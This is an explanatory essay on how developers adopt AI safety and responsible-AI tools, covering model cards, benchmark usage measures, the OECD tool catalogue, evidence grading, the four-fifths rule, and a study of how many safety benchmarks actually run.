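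The 2026 study also found that among these 500 models, the developer predicted how much safety documentation a card had, but the number of downloads did not. Meta and Google used many more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen team. Liang and colleagues had found fuller cards on the most popular models, but they compared the top 100 with tens of thousands of obscure ones. Once a model is popular enough to have a card, the card's contents seem to depend mainly on the habits of the company that wrote it.

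### An experiment with 42 model cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a good card attracts users. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for them. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was roughly 600 words long. The team uploaded 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

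In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while downloads in the control group did not change significantly.

The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and a holiday should also reduce downloads in the control group. The successful batch had 16 models, so a few that happened to become popular could have produced much of the result. The journal version moved the experiment to its supplementary figures and dropped it from the abstract, which seems appropriate given the strength of the evidence.

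Even a clear increase in downloads would show only that cards make a model more attractive, not that anyone read the section on limitations or chose a different model because of it. Still, more downloads for 40 minutes' work might be a good reason for a developer to write a card, and a larger trial would take few resources to run.

### What each measure misses

Researchers who want to know how widely developers use a tool usually have to rely on indirect signs.

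Stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, measure awareness of a tool more than adoption. A star is a public bookmark that takes one click, doesn't require installing anything, and usually stays in place after the person has lost interest.

Citation counts don't measure how many developers use a safety tool. Most product teams don't write papers, so a company can run a benchmark before every launch without ever citing it. Researchers may also cite a benchmark only to say that it exists or has flaws.

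Downloads are a closer measure of actual use, but they count copies rather than runs. A team whose automatic test fetches a dataset every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that saves the dataset on its own servers adds one, however many models it tests. Many tools have no usable download count. Half of the datasets in *SafetyPrompts* were available only on GitHub, which doesn't show the public how often people copy a project's files.

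Release documents are better evidence of use when they contain a score, since somebody must have run the test to get it. They usually describe a model at launch, so they don't show whether testing started later or stopped after the first version. They also leave out nearly all the companies that build on other people's models.

Interviews and surveys are the only methods here that can detect private use. Their results depend on who agrees to take part and what those people remember or are willing to admit. They also tend to show that someone uses a tool, but not on how many models or with which settings.

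Private use is the largest gap in the public record. When a developer publishes no score for a benchmark, as with StrongREJECT, it may still have run the benchmark privately or used a similar internal test. It may also have copied questions from the benchmark into a larger internal test, which uses the published tool without leaving a public record. If the developer writes its own test from scratch, the published tool is unused, but the safety check may be as good or better. The 11 releases in *SafetyPrompts* that relied on undisclosed data could include any mixture of internal tests with borrowed questions and tests written from scratch.

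This makes the true figure very uncertain. Eight of the 29 releases reported a TruthfulQA score, so at least 28% had been tested with it. If developers privately ran the test on all of the other 21, the true figure would be 100%. If they ran it on half of them, it would be about 64%. The release documents contain no evidence about which of these figures is closer.

Private testing is also less useful to outsiders. It can help a company decide whether to launch a model, but customers and regulators can't compare the results with another company's, and nobody outside can check how the company ran the test. The number of published scores is therefore a fair measure of how useful a benchmark is to outsiders, but a poor measure of whether developers run it.

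Surveys would narrow the range considerably if they asked a company which of its last ten models it ran the benchmark on, and which questions and scoring rule it used. The company could answer from its own records without revealing any scores.

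## Catalogues of tools and the evidence behind what they list

Developers have to find a published tool before they can use it, and they should have some reason to think it will help before they spend a week on it. Catalogues, which are public, searchable collections of tools, can solve the problem of finding tools. Many offer little evidence that the tools help, although people can easily take a listing as a sign that somebody has tested the tool.

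One of the largest catalogues belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* covers software, checklists, training courses, standards and almost anything else that might help people apply those principles. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, counted 938 tools in it on 17 July 2025. Of 20 recent entries on display in mid-November 2026, 14 had been added since 4 November, but the OECD also removes old entries, so the total now could be well above 938 or still close to it.

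### How a tool gets into the catalogue

Anyone can submit a tool to the OECD's catalogue, including the people who made it. The OECD also searches GitHub for AI projects and automatically adds the popular ones. New metrics come from Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their code and benchmark results. Other collections supply entries too. Khullar's *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue* describes one such arrangement, for a database of AI standards.

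Each entry then needs labels so that people can find it. For the GitHub projects, ChatGPT assigns labels such as the principle a tool serves, the stage of development it suits and the people who should use it. The OECD says these labels are then reviewed. A developer can filter the list, read a short description of each matching tool, and follow a link to it. Users can also submit "use cases", or accounts of their experience with a tool.

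If nobody updates an entry for two years, the OECD removes it.

### What an entry tells a developer

The OECD submission form requires a description of at most 80 words, at least one link, and the submitter's relation to the tool, but it does not require a test result.

The OECD says that its staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but a disclaimer below the catalogue says that the tools "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". Both statements could be true if the staff check a tool's description but don't test the tool. A customer could easily miss this distinction, especially when a company advertises its listing. Holistic AI, which sells governance software and bias audits, called several of its products "approved tools" when it announced that the OECD had "accepted" them.

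The OECD selects GitHub projects for its catalogue by popularity. It gives the threshold as the top 1% of projects by stars and copies in one passage and as the top 10% in another. Meeting either threshold is little evidence that a tool works. Selecting by popularity also favours the tools that least need a catalogue, because thousands of programmers have already found them.

The labels are often too broad for a developer with a specific job in mind. Suppose a team is building a customer-service assistant that reads documents, and worries that somebody will hide instructions in a document to take control of the assistant. The catalogue has a tool for this, the Indirect Prompt Injection Lab, which the OECD added in November 2026. It runs five such attacks on a mock support assistant, with four separate defences and with none. But its stage label is "Verify & validate", which it shares with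 a test of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and two general test suites that cover topics from fairness to privacy. The team would probably have to know the term "prompt injection" to find the tool.

Some entries aren't safety tools. Twenty entries that the OECD displayed in August 2026 included a platform for building applications on language models, a system that finds leaks and other anomalies in water-meter data from Amazon's buildings, and Amazon's AI model Nova Premier. The water system may well serve the OECD's principles, which include general well-being, but it is of little use to somebody who wants to test a chatbot.

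An entry also doesn't show whether anybody uses the tool. Use cases could help, but they are voluntary, and a tool's maker has much more reason to write one than somebody who gave up on the tool after two days.

The two-year rule catches some dead tools and misses others, because it depends on whether someone updates the entry. A company can update the description of software it stopped maintaining long ago. A good checklist that needs no changes could disappear because its author forgot about the listing. Tools can also be listed late. TrustLLM, one of the general test suites, has an upload date of October 2026, more than two years after its makers presented it at a conference.

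### Jobs with many tools and jobs with few

Papademas and colleagues found that transparency was the most common purpose of tools in the OECD catalogue, followed by fairness and robustness. Far fewer tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental impact, and training materials were the rarest type of tool.

These results depend on the OECD's labels, which the researchers used without checking them entry by entry. A tool that explains a model's decisions could easily be listed under transparency, so the shortage of explainability tools may partly reflect the labelling. The shortage of tools for environmental impact is harder to explain this way, because that category overlaps much less with the others.

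For *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) searched two academic databases, went through 1,313 papers and five earlier reviews, and found 226 tools. They classified each tool by who it was for and which of nine stages of an AI project it dealt with, from deciding whether to build the system to monitoring it afterwards. Two researchers labelled a subset of the tools independently and agreed closely.

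Most of the tools were for designers and developers, and dealt with collecting data, processing it, building the model or testing it. Few were for an organisation's leaders, the people who use the finished system, or the communities it affects. Few dealt with the early stages, when someone decides what problem to solve and whether AI is a sensible way to solve it.

This gap is a problem because some of the most effective safety decisions come early. A hospital manager considering a system that predicts which patients will miss appointments can still decide not to buy it. By the time a developer runs a fairness toolkit on the finished model, abandoning the system is usually expensive.

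The sorting rules affect the size of the gap. Kuehnert and colleagues classified tools by the stage they address rather than the stage at which people use them, so a model card counts under model building even though its readers mostly see it after release. They also left out papers that didn't make clear who should use a tool or when. Papademas and colleagues found a similar gap in planning and data collection, but only in the catalogue's 24 certification schemes. The gap is less surprising there because certifiers usually examine something that already exists.

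### How many tools anyone has tested

Only 36.3% of the 226 tools (about 82) came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective. Kuehnert and colleagues counted pilot programmes and experiments as evidence, but also hypothetical case studies, in which the authors imagine how somebody might use the tool. The number of tools with good evidence of an effect must therefore be well below 82. However, the reviewers looked for checks in the publications that introduced the tools, so they would have missed any tests that other people ran later.

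In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) analysed 37 publications that discussed evaluations of 27 tools, so their sample left out the many tools that nobody had evaluated. Even among these tools, most evaluations were about usability, and most of those had a few people try the tool in a laboratory setting. Most evaluations didn't consider whether the tool achieved its purpose.

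Usability is how easily the intended people can use a tool. Effectiveness, as Berman and colleagues define it, requires a causal link between using the tool and getting the intended result. For example, a form for documenting datasets may be meant to stop people from misusing the data. If twelve engineers fill in the form without trouble and say they like it, that is evidence of usability. Evidence of effectiveness would have to show that using the form makes teams misuse data less often.

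The shortage of effectiveness studies has fairly ordinary causes. A large company could test the form by giving it to 20 of its 40 product teams, chosen at random, and counting how often each half trained a model on data whose licence didn't allow it. This would take months, whereas a usability study takes a few weeks, and misuse might be so rare that 40 teams were too few to show a difference. For goals such as fairness, people may not even agree on what to count. Berman and colleagues also cite an older criticism of software research, that authors feel obliged to include a usability experiment, however flawed, to get published.

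Lessons from medicine are hard to apply to most AI safety tools because we can't yet make Proctor's distinction between a poor treatment and poor delivery. Low use of a tool might mean that people are failing to adopt something valuable, or it might be no loss.

### Disputed measures in official tools

A tool can also do harm, for example by producing a number that reassures people more than it should. *Risky Analysis*, a report by Kaye and Dixon (2023) for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, reviewed 18 AI governance tools from national governments and international bodies. It checked them for three measures that researchers had criticised: the explanation methods SHAP and LIME, and fairness measures based on the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline. Seven of the tools (38.9%) mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one.

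The 38% includes documents that only mention a criticised method or a toolkit containing one, so it does not show that 38% of official tools are faulty. A US Government Accountability Office framework is among the seven because it mentions IBM's toolkit AIF360 as an example of guidance that agencies might consider, and AIF360 contains much more than the criticised measure. Chile's standard terms for buying AI list LIME as a possible way to explain a system. A Singaporean document that suggested SHAP and LIME also included a warning that such methods may introduce bias of their own.

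The OECD catalogue is another of the seven. Kaye and Dixon flagged 15 of its entries, 12 for SHAP, LIME or related methods and three for the four-fifths rule. One of the 12 is Data Shapley, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's performance. It shares some mathematics with SHAP but has a different purpose, so criticisms of SHAP as a way of explaining decisions don't automatically apply to it.

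Still, the review is good evidence that official bodies share disputed methods, often without telling readers about the dispute. LIME's weakness is simple enough to explain in a catalogue entry. LIME explains a single decision by generating random variations of the case, recording the model's output for each, and fitting a simple formula to those outputs. Because the variations are random, running LIME twice on the same decision can produce two different explanations.

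### What goes wrong with the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines on employee selection that US federal agencies issued in 1978. An employer calculates the share of applicants it selects from each group, then divides each group's share by the highest share. A result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact" on that group. If a firm hires 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, which is below 0.8.

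Investigators use the rule as a starting point. Under the guidelines, a difference smaller than the rule's threshold can still be adverse impact, and a larger one may not be. In June 2023 the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission called the rule "a check" and warned employers against relying on it alone.

Software makers coded the four-fifths (80%) rule into their tools anyway. AIF360, for example, includes a "disparate impact remover", whose documentation cites a 2015 paper that based a measure on the rule. The remover changes the input data to make the groups look more alike, while keeping the order of people within each group. Guidance from Singapore's financial regulator also refers to the rule, although it comes from American hiring.

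The following made-up cases show how a fixed threshold can mislead.

| Case | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm, applicants hired | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.75 | Fails |
| Large firm, applicants hired | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,100 of 10,000 | 0.82 | Passes |
| Bank, loans approved | 980 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.92 | Passes |

The small firm fails, but hiring one more applicant from group B would make its rates equal. The large firm passes although group B has 900 fewer successful applicants, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The bank passes comfortably, but it refuses 100 people in group B and only 20 in group A. A customer in group B is five times as likely to be turned down, a difference that barely shows in the ratio of approvals.

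The choice of groups also matters. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and an employer accepts 50 Black men, 30 Black women, 30 white men and 50 white women. The employer has accepted 40% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, and the same share of men and women, so a tool that checks race and sex separately reports a perfect ratio of 1.0 for each. Yet Black women are accepted only 60% as often as Black men. Researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering".

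The ratio can still be useful as a first look at hiring data. But a developer who installs a package sees only a pass or a fail, with no sign that the threshold came from another country's employment guidelines. Kaye and Dixon think this problem is less widely known than the criticisms of SHAP, and harder to spot, because the tools that contain the rule often don't name it.

### Catalogues that grade the evidence

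Medicine and social policy have had catalogues with much stricter entry rules. The table compares the OECD catalogue with three that US government agencies set up.

| Catalogue | What an entry needed | What readers learned about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Guideline Clearinghouse (medicine) | A guideline based on a systematic review of the evidence, and written or reviewed within five years | How its authors had found and judged the evidence |
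| National Registry of Evidence-based Programs and Practices (mental health and addiction) | At least one experiment or similar study of the programme | Outside reviewers' ratings of the results |
| What Works Clearinghouse (education) | A study of the teaching method or product | Whether the study's design could support a claim about cause and effect |
| OECD catalogue | A description and a link, or popularity on GitHub | Whatever the maker or a user chose to say |

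Berman and colleagues find the What Works Clearinghouse the most interesting model for AI because its staff assess the quality of the evaluations. A randomised trial that loses few participants can get the top rating, but a study that compares pupils who used a product with similar pupils who didn't can get only the second-best, since the two groups may have differed from the start.

Guideline writers in medicine mostly use the GRADE system, which sorts evidence into four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies were badly run, contradicted each other, involved the wrong patients or outcomes, or were too small to give a precise answer, or if failures probably went unpublished. They can also raise it, for instance when the effect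 is very large.

GRADE reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, which would suit AI safety tools well. A fairness toolkit might have decent evidence that engineers can install and navigate it, but very weak evidence that it makes lending decisions fairer. A bank would learn more from a catalogue entry with two ratings than from an 80-word description. For most tools the second rating would have to be "nobody has tested this", but that would also be useful to know, and publishing it might embarrass a few makers into running a test.

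However, ratings are only as reliable as the rules used to assign them. In a 2017 article, the public health researcher Dennis Gorman asked whether the national registry had "lost its way" and criticised the thin evidence behind some of its newer entries. The registry's parent agency stopped the work around the start of 2018, and the official in charge, Elinore McCance-Katz, said the registry's approach had been flawed. A weak programme with an official rating is arguably worse than one with no rating, because people have more reason to trust it.

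### When the funding ends

The National Guideline Clearinghouse went offline in July 2018, after nearly 20 years, because its federal funding ran out. ECRI, the non-profit contractor which had run the site, opened a replacement later that year. Doctors could still get the guidelines from the societies that wrote them, but they lost the single place to search and compare them, and the staff who rejected guidelines that didn't meet the clearinghouse's standard.

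AI researchers had a similar loss in July 2025, when Meta shut down Papers with Code. Its leaderboards had collected published scores for thousands of benchmarks, so anyone could look up a safety benchmark and see which models had results on it. For many benchmarks, this was probably the nearest thing to a public record of use. Copies of the old data survive but don't record new scores, and Hugging Face started a page for popular new papers. The OECD says in its account of its methods that new metrics come from Papers with Code, but that supply ended when the site shut down.

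Catalogues are therefore hard to sustain too, because checking entries takes skilled people and more thorough checks cost more. The OECD's lighter approach to checking may make its catalogue easier to sustain, but it also makes the entries less informative.

### Good reasons to decline a tool

A company that looks through a catalogue and uses none of the tools may be behaving sensibly. Staff time spent on a tool with no known effect could have gone into a test the company already knows to be useful. A tool can also give false assurance, a risk that both Kaye and Dixon, and Kuehnert and colleagues, warn about. A manager who sees a passing result from a fairness package may cancel the slower human review that would have found a problem the package missed.

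A tool may also measure the wrong thing. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They combined each model's scores on standard ability tests into one number, weighting the tests to capture the most variation across the many models they studied. Then they calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with that number.

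Scores on several benchmarks tracked models' general ability very closely, including scores on TruthfulQA, the dataset that developers in the *SafetyPrompts* review reported most often. On such a benchmark, a developer can expect a better score from the next, more capable model without doing any safety work, and may then present the improvement as progress on safety. Scores on other benchmarks, including some for social bias, didn't rise with ability in the same way, so those benchmarks are more likely to measure something separate.

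A benchmark with a high correlation can still be worth keeping. More capable models may in fact repeat fewer falsehoods, and a company deciding whether to launch a medical chatbot needs to know how often it gets things wrong, whatever the cause. The correlation is a problem mainly for a company that wants to know whether its safety work is having an effect, or for a customer comparing how much effort two companies have put into safety. The results come from 2024 models, and the pattern could be different for current ones.

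A chatbot developer might not run TruthfulQA because its general tests already provide the same information, which could be a good reason, or because nobody requires it to. The two cases would look identical in a count of published scores.

### The cost of waiting for proof

Much of the proof that a tool works can come only from using it, so if every company waits for proof, nobody will produce it. Berman and colleagues, who have built such tools, want more tests of effectiveness but accept that too narrow a focus on evaluation could suppress new ideas. While companies wait, they keep releasing AI systems, and any harm that an untested tool would have prevented still happens.

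Kate Kaye's later work partly supports this reply. *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (Kaye, 2025) compares tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore. Kaye still thinks that tools need a proper assessment before release, but she concludes that some shortcomings may appear only when people use the tools.

The clearest example is Canada, whose government has since April 2019 required an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores the risk of an automated decision system. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that agencies including the national police and the veterans' department have completed it, and that its designers have revised it repeatedly over the same period. They would have had much less information to work from if they had held it back until it was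 finished. Its use and revision do not show whether the assessment has made any government system safer.

Chile's social security regulator, SUSESO, faced an obstacle outside the tool itself. It wanted to automate part of its work on medical claims and had to balance ethical concerns against purchasing criteria that focused on cost, according to Digital Government Hub's summary of an article by Kaye. A laboratory test of the ethical criteria would be unlikely to reveal that conflict.

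Whether to try an unproven tool depends a good deal on what it would replace. Suppose a benchmark takes three staff days to run and has a 10% chance of catching a flaw that would otherwise take 60 days to fix. On average it saves six days, more than the three it takes, so it is worth running even though it will probably find nothing. Now suppose a good score would lead the team to skip a manual review, and skipping it carries a 10% chance of missing a different flaw that would also take 60 days to fix. Skipping the review loses six days on average, which leaves the team three days worse off than if it had not run the benchmark.

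An untested tool is therefore much more worth trying as an addition to existing checks than as a substitute for them, and more worth trying when it takes little work to try and is easy to drop. If a flaw could kill people, even a small chance of catching it would justify far more than three days' work, but skipping the manual review would also be far more dangerous.

No single company has much reason to pay for a careful trial of a tool, since its competitors would learn as much from the result as it would. Governments or groups of companies could share the cost, as they do for some medical research. The OECD's use cases would be an obvious place to publish the results, including cases where a tool made no difference.

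## Whether a tool runs, costs little effort and fits daily work

To try a published benchmark, a company needs an engineer to install the code, connect it to the company's model and make sense of the result, usually alongside other work. The trial can easily end during this work, before anyone finds out whether the benchmark is any good.

### Rogers's five attributes

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, the sociologist Everett Rogers argued that people judge a new idea or technology by five attributes, and that these judgements affect how fast it spreads. The definitions below come from Overbye-Thompson, Hamilton and Siew's *A diffusion of innovations measurement scale* (2025). The right-hand column applies them to StrongREJECT, the benchmark of harmful requests.

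| Attribute | Meaning | Question for a team considering StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | It seems better than the alternatives | Does it find harmful answers that the team's own tests miss? |
| Compatibility | It fits people's values, needs and experience | Do its questions cover harms that the team's product could cause? |
| Complexity | It seems hard to understand or use | How much work does it take to set up the test and interpret a score? |
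| Trialability | People can test it before they commit to it | Can an engineer try a few questions in an afternoon? |
| Observability | People can see others using it and benefiting from it | Can the team see who else runs it and what they learned? |

Complexity discourages adoption, and the other four attributes encourage it.

StrongREJECT has a clear advantage over a test that only counts refusals. If a model agrees to explain how to make a weapon and then produces nonsense, a refusal count classes the answer as dangerous, while StrongREJECT scores how useful the answer is. But StrongREJECT's observability is poor because developers rarely publish their scores. Overbye-Thompson and colleagues point out that software is generally less observable than hardware.

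Rogers's attributes describe how potential users perceive a tool, and those perceptions may be wrong. An engineer who spent a week struggling with one badly documented benchmark may expect the same from the next and never try it, even if it installs in ten minutes.

### Instructions that people can follow

Medicine has a more detailed checklist for finding problems in a guideline, ideally before publication. *The GuideLine Implementability Appraisal (GLIA)* (Shiffman, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) sets out 31 questions in ten groups. Seven concern the guideline as a whole, and a panel asks the other 24 about each recommendation. Each "no" marks a barrier that someone may be able to remove. The checklist has no total score because some barriers matter much more than others.

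The two critical groups are decidability, whether a clinician can tell when a recommendation applies, and executability, whether they can tell what to do. Other groups cover matters such as whether anyone can measure compliance, whether the advice allows for differences between patients, and whether it requires new equipment or skills.

Shiffman and colleagues tried the checklist on a draft guideline about fluid in the middle ear. The draft told doctors to record certain physical findings at a child's "initial assessment". But doctors who see a child repeatedly might not agree on which visit is the initial one, and a later passage called for the same findings at every visit. After the appraisal, the guideline's developers changed the wording to "each assessment".

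Even good guidelines can do badly on this kind of appraisal. Van Dijk, Nelen and colleagues (2011), in *The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology guideline*, asked ten experts to appraise the society's guideline on endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside it. An earlier review had rated the guideline's methods the best among the society's 11 guidelines. The panel found only two of its 36 recommendations straightforward to implement. Five contained no action, and the other 29 had at least one barrier. Some used phrases such as "consideration should be given", which leave a doctor unsure whether to act. Others required facilities that not every hospital has, such as an MRI scanner.

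A single barrier may not be serious, though. Six of the ten experts still thought the whole guideline was probably or definitely implementable.

The same questions apply to benchmarks. Suppose a company's policy is to "test resistance to jailbreaks with StrongREJECT before deployment". This fails on decidability because engineers can't tell whether a fine-tuned version or a change to the chatbot's standing instructions counts as a deployment. It also fails on executability because it doesn't specify which jailbreaks and settings to use, or what to do about a bad score. A better version might be: "Before every public release and after every fine-tuning run, run all the questions with the five listed jailbreaks at the product's normal settings, and send any score above the agreed limit to the safety lead." Two engineers following this version would run much the same test.

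There is less evidence that the checklist improves practice. In a small check, its results matched experts' ranking of three recommendations, from aspirin for heart attacks (the easiest to implement) to investigating fainting (the hardest). Shiffman and colleagues left open whether using the checklist leads to better care. The endometriosis experts needed an average of four hours each to apply it, and some found the work boring.

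### Running 31 safety benchmarks

A more direct way to check software is to try running it. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run 31 safety benchmarks, which were all they could find on three topics from the period between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and November 2024. Twelve covered jailbreaks, 13 covered hallucination (a model's invention of false information), and six covered prompt injection.

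Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently downloaded the available code and followed its instructions on a server with four powerful graphics processors. They ran the example scripts supplied with the benchmark and recorded any repairs. If a script still didn't work after four hours, they marked it as not runnable. When their results differed, the study used the better one. The tests took more than 220 hours of work.

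| Result | Benchmarks | Share of the 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 | 39% |
| Ran after repairs | 9 | 29% |
| Did not run | 3 | 10% |
| Had no public code to run | 7 | 23% |

Of the 24 benchmarks with public code, half ran unchanged. Chu and colleagues sometimes say that 61% of all the benchmarks needed modification, but that figure includes seven with no public code.

Most of the repairs were routine. Often the code needed a different version of a library (a package of ready-made code) from the one installed, or looked for files in a folder that didn't exist on the tester's machine. Only five of the 31 benchmarks (16%) had flawless installation guides. Another four had guides that worked but left out version numbers, 14 had guides with problems, and one had no useful guide.

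For the benchmarks that ran, debugging and running the examples took about two hours on average. That's very little for a company that spends months on a model, but a team comparing ten benchmarks would need about 20 hours before testing its own model on any of them. The average also excludes the benchmarks that didn't run, and the testers were specialists with good hardware. An engineer at a small firm that builds on other companies' models would probably take longer.

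The study found no significant improvement in runnability over time. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because the study covers only two benchmarks from its earliest half-year and three from its latest. Of the safety benchmarks, 87% had public repositories (online project folders), compared with 44% of the other papers on the same topics.

### Which benchmarks researchers cite

Chu and colleagues then asked whether benchmarks that are easier to run get more use. There is no central record of who runs a benchmark, so they mainly measured each paper's citations per day since its release, excluding self-citations.

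In the study, papers with runnable code were cited at a significantly higher rate than papers with no accessible code. This was also true of papers whose code ran without changes, but papers whose code needed repairs had no significant advantage. However, citation rates did not differ significantly between these last two groups. The study therefore gives some reason to publish working code, but doesn't show that a better installation guide would attract more users.

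The researchers scored each project's coding style with Pylint, a program that checks code against common standards, and found no significant correlation between these scores and citations. This is not surprising, since most users want a result from the benchmark and never read its code.

Citations were much more closely related to the authors' standing. The rank correlation between a paper's citation rate and the highest h-index among its authors was 0.71. (A researcher has an h-index of 30 if 30 of their papers have at least 30 citations each.) A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the benchmarks were in exactly the same order on both measures, and 0 would mean that the two orders had no consistent relationship. Well-known authors didn't have significantly better code, so an author's reputation is a poor guide to how easily a benchmark will run.

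The correlation does not show that fame causes adoption. Well-known researchers may attract attention whatever they publish, but they may also have better ideas, or more colleagues to help test the questions. Chu and colleagues had no way to measure each benchmark's scientific quality, so they couldn't separate these explanations. The result is also partly circular, because an h-index is calculated from citation counts. People who write papers that others like to cite will tend to have both a high h-index and a highly cited benchmark.

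Popularity could also lead to working code, because a popular benchmark has more users who report faults and its authors have more reason to fix them. The researchers tested the code after most of the citations had accumulated, so their results don't show whether working code led to popularity or the reverse.

Citations are also a weak measure of use, since most product teams don't write papers. The study's two public signs of interest, the rates at which benchmarks gained citations and GitHub stars, agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.47). These results mostly concern what researchers notice, and a company choosing a test for its next release may have different priorities.

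### Repairs that can change the test

Repairs take time and can make scores hard to compare. If two companies fix a broken benchmark differently, they may run slightly different tests under the same name.

Chu and colleagues found an example in OpenAI's Python library, which programs use to send questions to the company's models. Version 1.0 replaced the old commands with new ones, so older code stopped working. Of the 27 benchmarks with public repositories, 21 used the library. Four of those used the old commands without specifying a version. Another two mixed old and new commands, so no single version could run them. Both testers got the benchmarks to run, one by rewriting the commands according to OpenAI's instructions and the other by adding code that translated the old commands or by altering the library itself.

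The study doesn't report whether these repairs changed any scores. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) gives better evidence that small differences in setup matter. The three maintain a shared collection of benchmarks. Before accepting a new version of a benchmark, they compare its results with the original authors' and investigate any difference of more than 5%. They say such differences are fairly common because authors often don't publish settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

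Suppose one company reports that its model gave harmful answers to 8% of a benchmark's questions and another reports 12%. If both had to repair the benchmark's code, a customer can't tell whether the second model is less safe or the second company's repair changed the test. A coding agent could repair the code faster than a person, but two agents could also choose different repairs, and their users might be less likely to notice.

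Benchmark authors can prevent much of this by naming the exact library versions their code needs and including a short example that works with them. They can also supply a container, which packages the code with the software it needs, though only one of the benchmarks Chu and colleagues tested had one. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a shared format for publishing results that records each score with the context needed to interpret it. This should help people spot differences between tests, if testers record what they changed.

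### Toolkits for people who can act alone

A tool that runs without errors can still be hard to use at work. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, studied the instructions and other documents that came with 27 AI ethics toolkits, 16 of them from technology companies. They chose these from 57 candidates found in 2021, looking for variety and some sign of actual use. The toolkits ranged from software for measuring bias to worksheets, cards and discussion exercises.

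Most of the toolkits suited individual engineers, data scientists or small technical teams who had the power to change a product's design. Many of the software toolkits fitted into programs these people already use. One, Deon, let a data scientist create an ethics checklist by typing a command.

The documents offered much less help with work that involved other people. Several told developers to consult groups that the system might harm, but said little about how to find those people or what to do if they objected to the product. A set of cards from the design firm IDEO recommended letting any team member call for a pause when a feature seemed wrong. But a manager would have to grant that authority, and may never see the cards.

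In Rogers's terms, these toolkits were compatible with engineers' software but not with how their companies made decisions. Wong and colleagues analysed documents rather than users, so their study doesn't show how often this mismatch stopped people from using the toolkits. Their sample is from 2021, and some of the toolkits may have changed since.

### Why changes after training are easier

For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies, all of whom knew how their company set priorities for responsible AI. Nine of them said that companies are far more likely to adopt easier measures.

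One participant, from a social media company, said its teams find fairness methods that adjust a model's results after training easier than those that change how it learns, because only the latter require coordination with many teams. The participant thought academic researchers often overlooked this.

Suppose a bank wants its lending model to approve the same share of reliable borrowers in each of two groups. It could change the training method, but one team might have to supply new data, another to alter the training software, and several more to retest products that use the model's scores. Or it could leave the model alone and change the score that applicants need for a loan, which a single team could do in a few days. The second method is more practical, even if researchers have shown that the first gives better results.

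But an easy method may do less. For example, a new cut-off changes who gets a loan without making the model better at predicting who will repay. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers look for other methods that fit as easily into companies' existing systems. Their evidence on this point comes from one person, so it's better treated as a plausible explanation than as a general finding about companies.

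Another participant, from a large financial firm, gave a different reason why safety work comes late. The firm had thousands of teams working on thousands of models, and about 80% of the models were experiments that never went into use, so most reviews done at the start would be wasted. Waiting until a model is nearly ready avoids this waste, but by then its developers think they have finished and see any further check as a delay.

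Five participants described getting around this by attaching fairness work to a job that was already under way. One made a fairness change during a move to new hardware, and another suggested that staff cleaning up a dataset could check it for bias at the same time. On-screen reminders for doctors use a similar idea, appearing while the doctor is already dealing with the patient.

### The same bug finder in two places

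The best numbers on fitting a tool into daily work come from ordinary software. Facebook's Infer is a static analysis tool, which looks for bugs in code without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes two ways the company delivered Infer's findings to programmers.

At first, Infer checked all the code in Facebook's Android app every night and listed the problems it found. The Infer team looked through the list and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the programmers who seemed best able to fix them. The programmers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

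The team then moved Infer into code review, where programmers submit changes for colleagues to check. Infer examined each change and posted comments beside the code. Programmers now fixed more than 70% of the problems it reported, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed. Facebook had cited a recent repair rate of about 80% when it released Infer to the public in 2015.

Facebook's programmers weren't surprised, and gave two reasons. To act on a report about code they aren't working on, programmers have to stop, remember how that code works, and then find their place again in the original task. During code review, they are already thinking about the code. The nightly reports also often went to someone with no current interest in the problem, while a comment on a new change goes to the person who just wrote the code.

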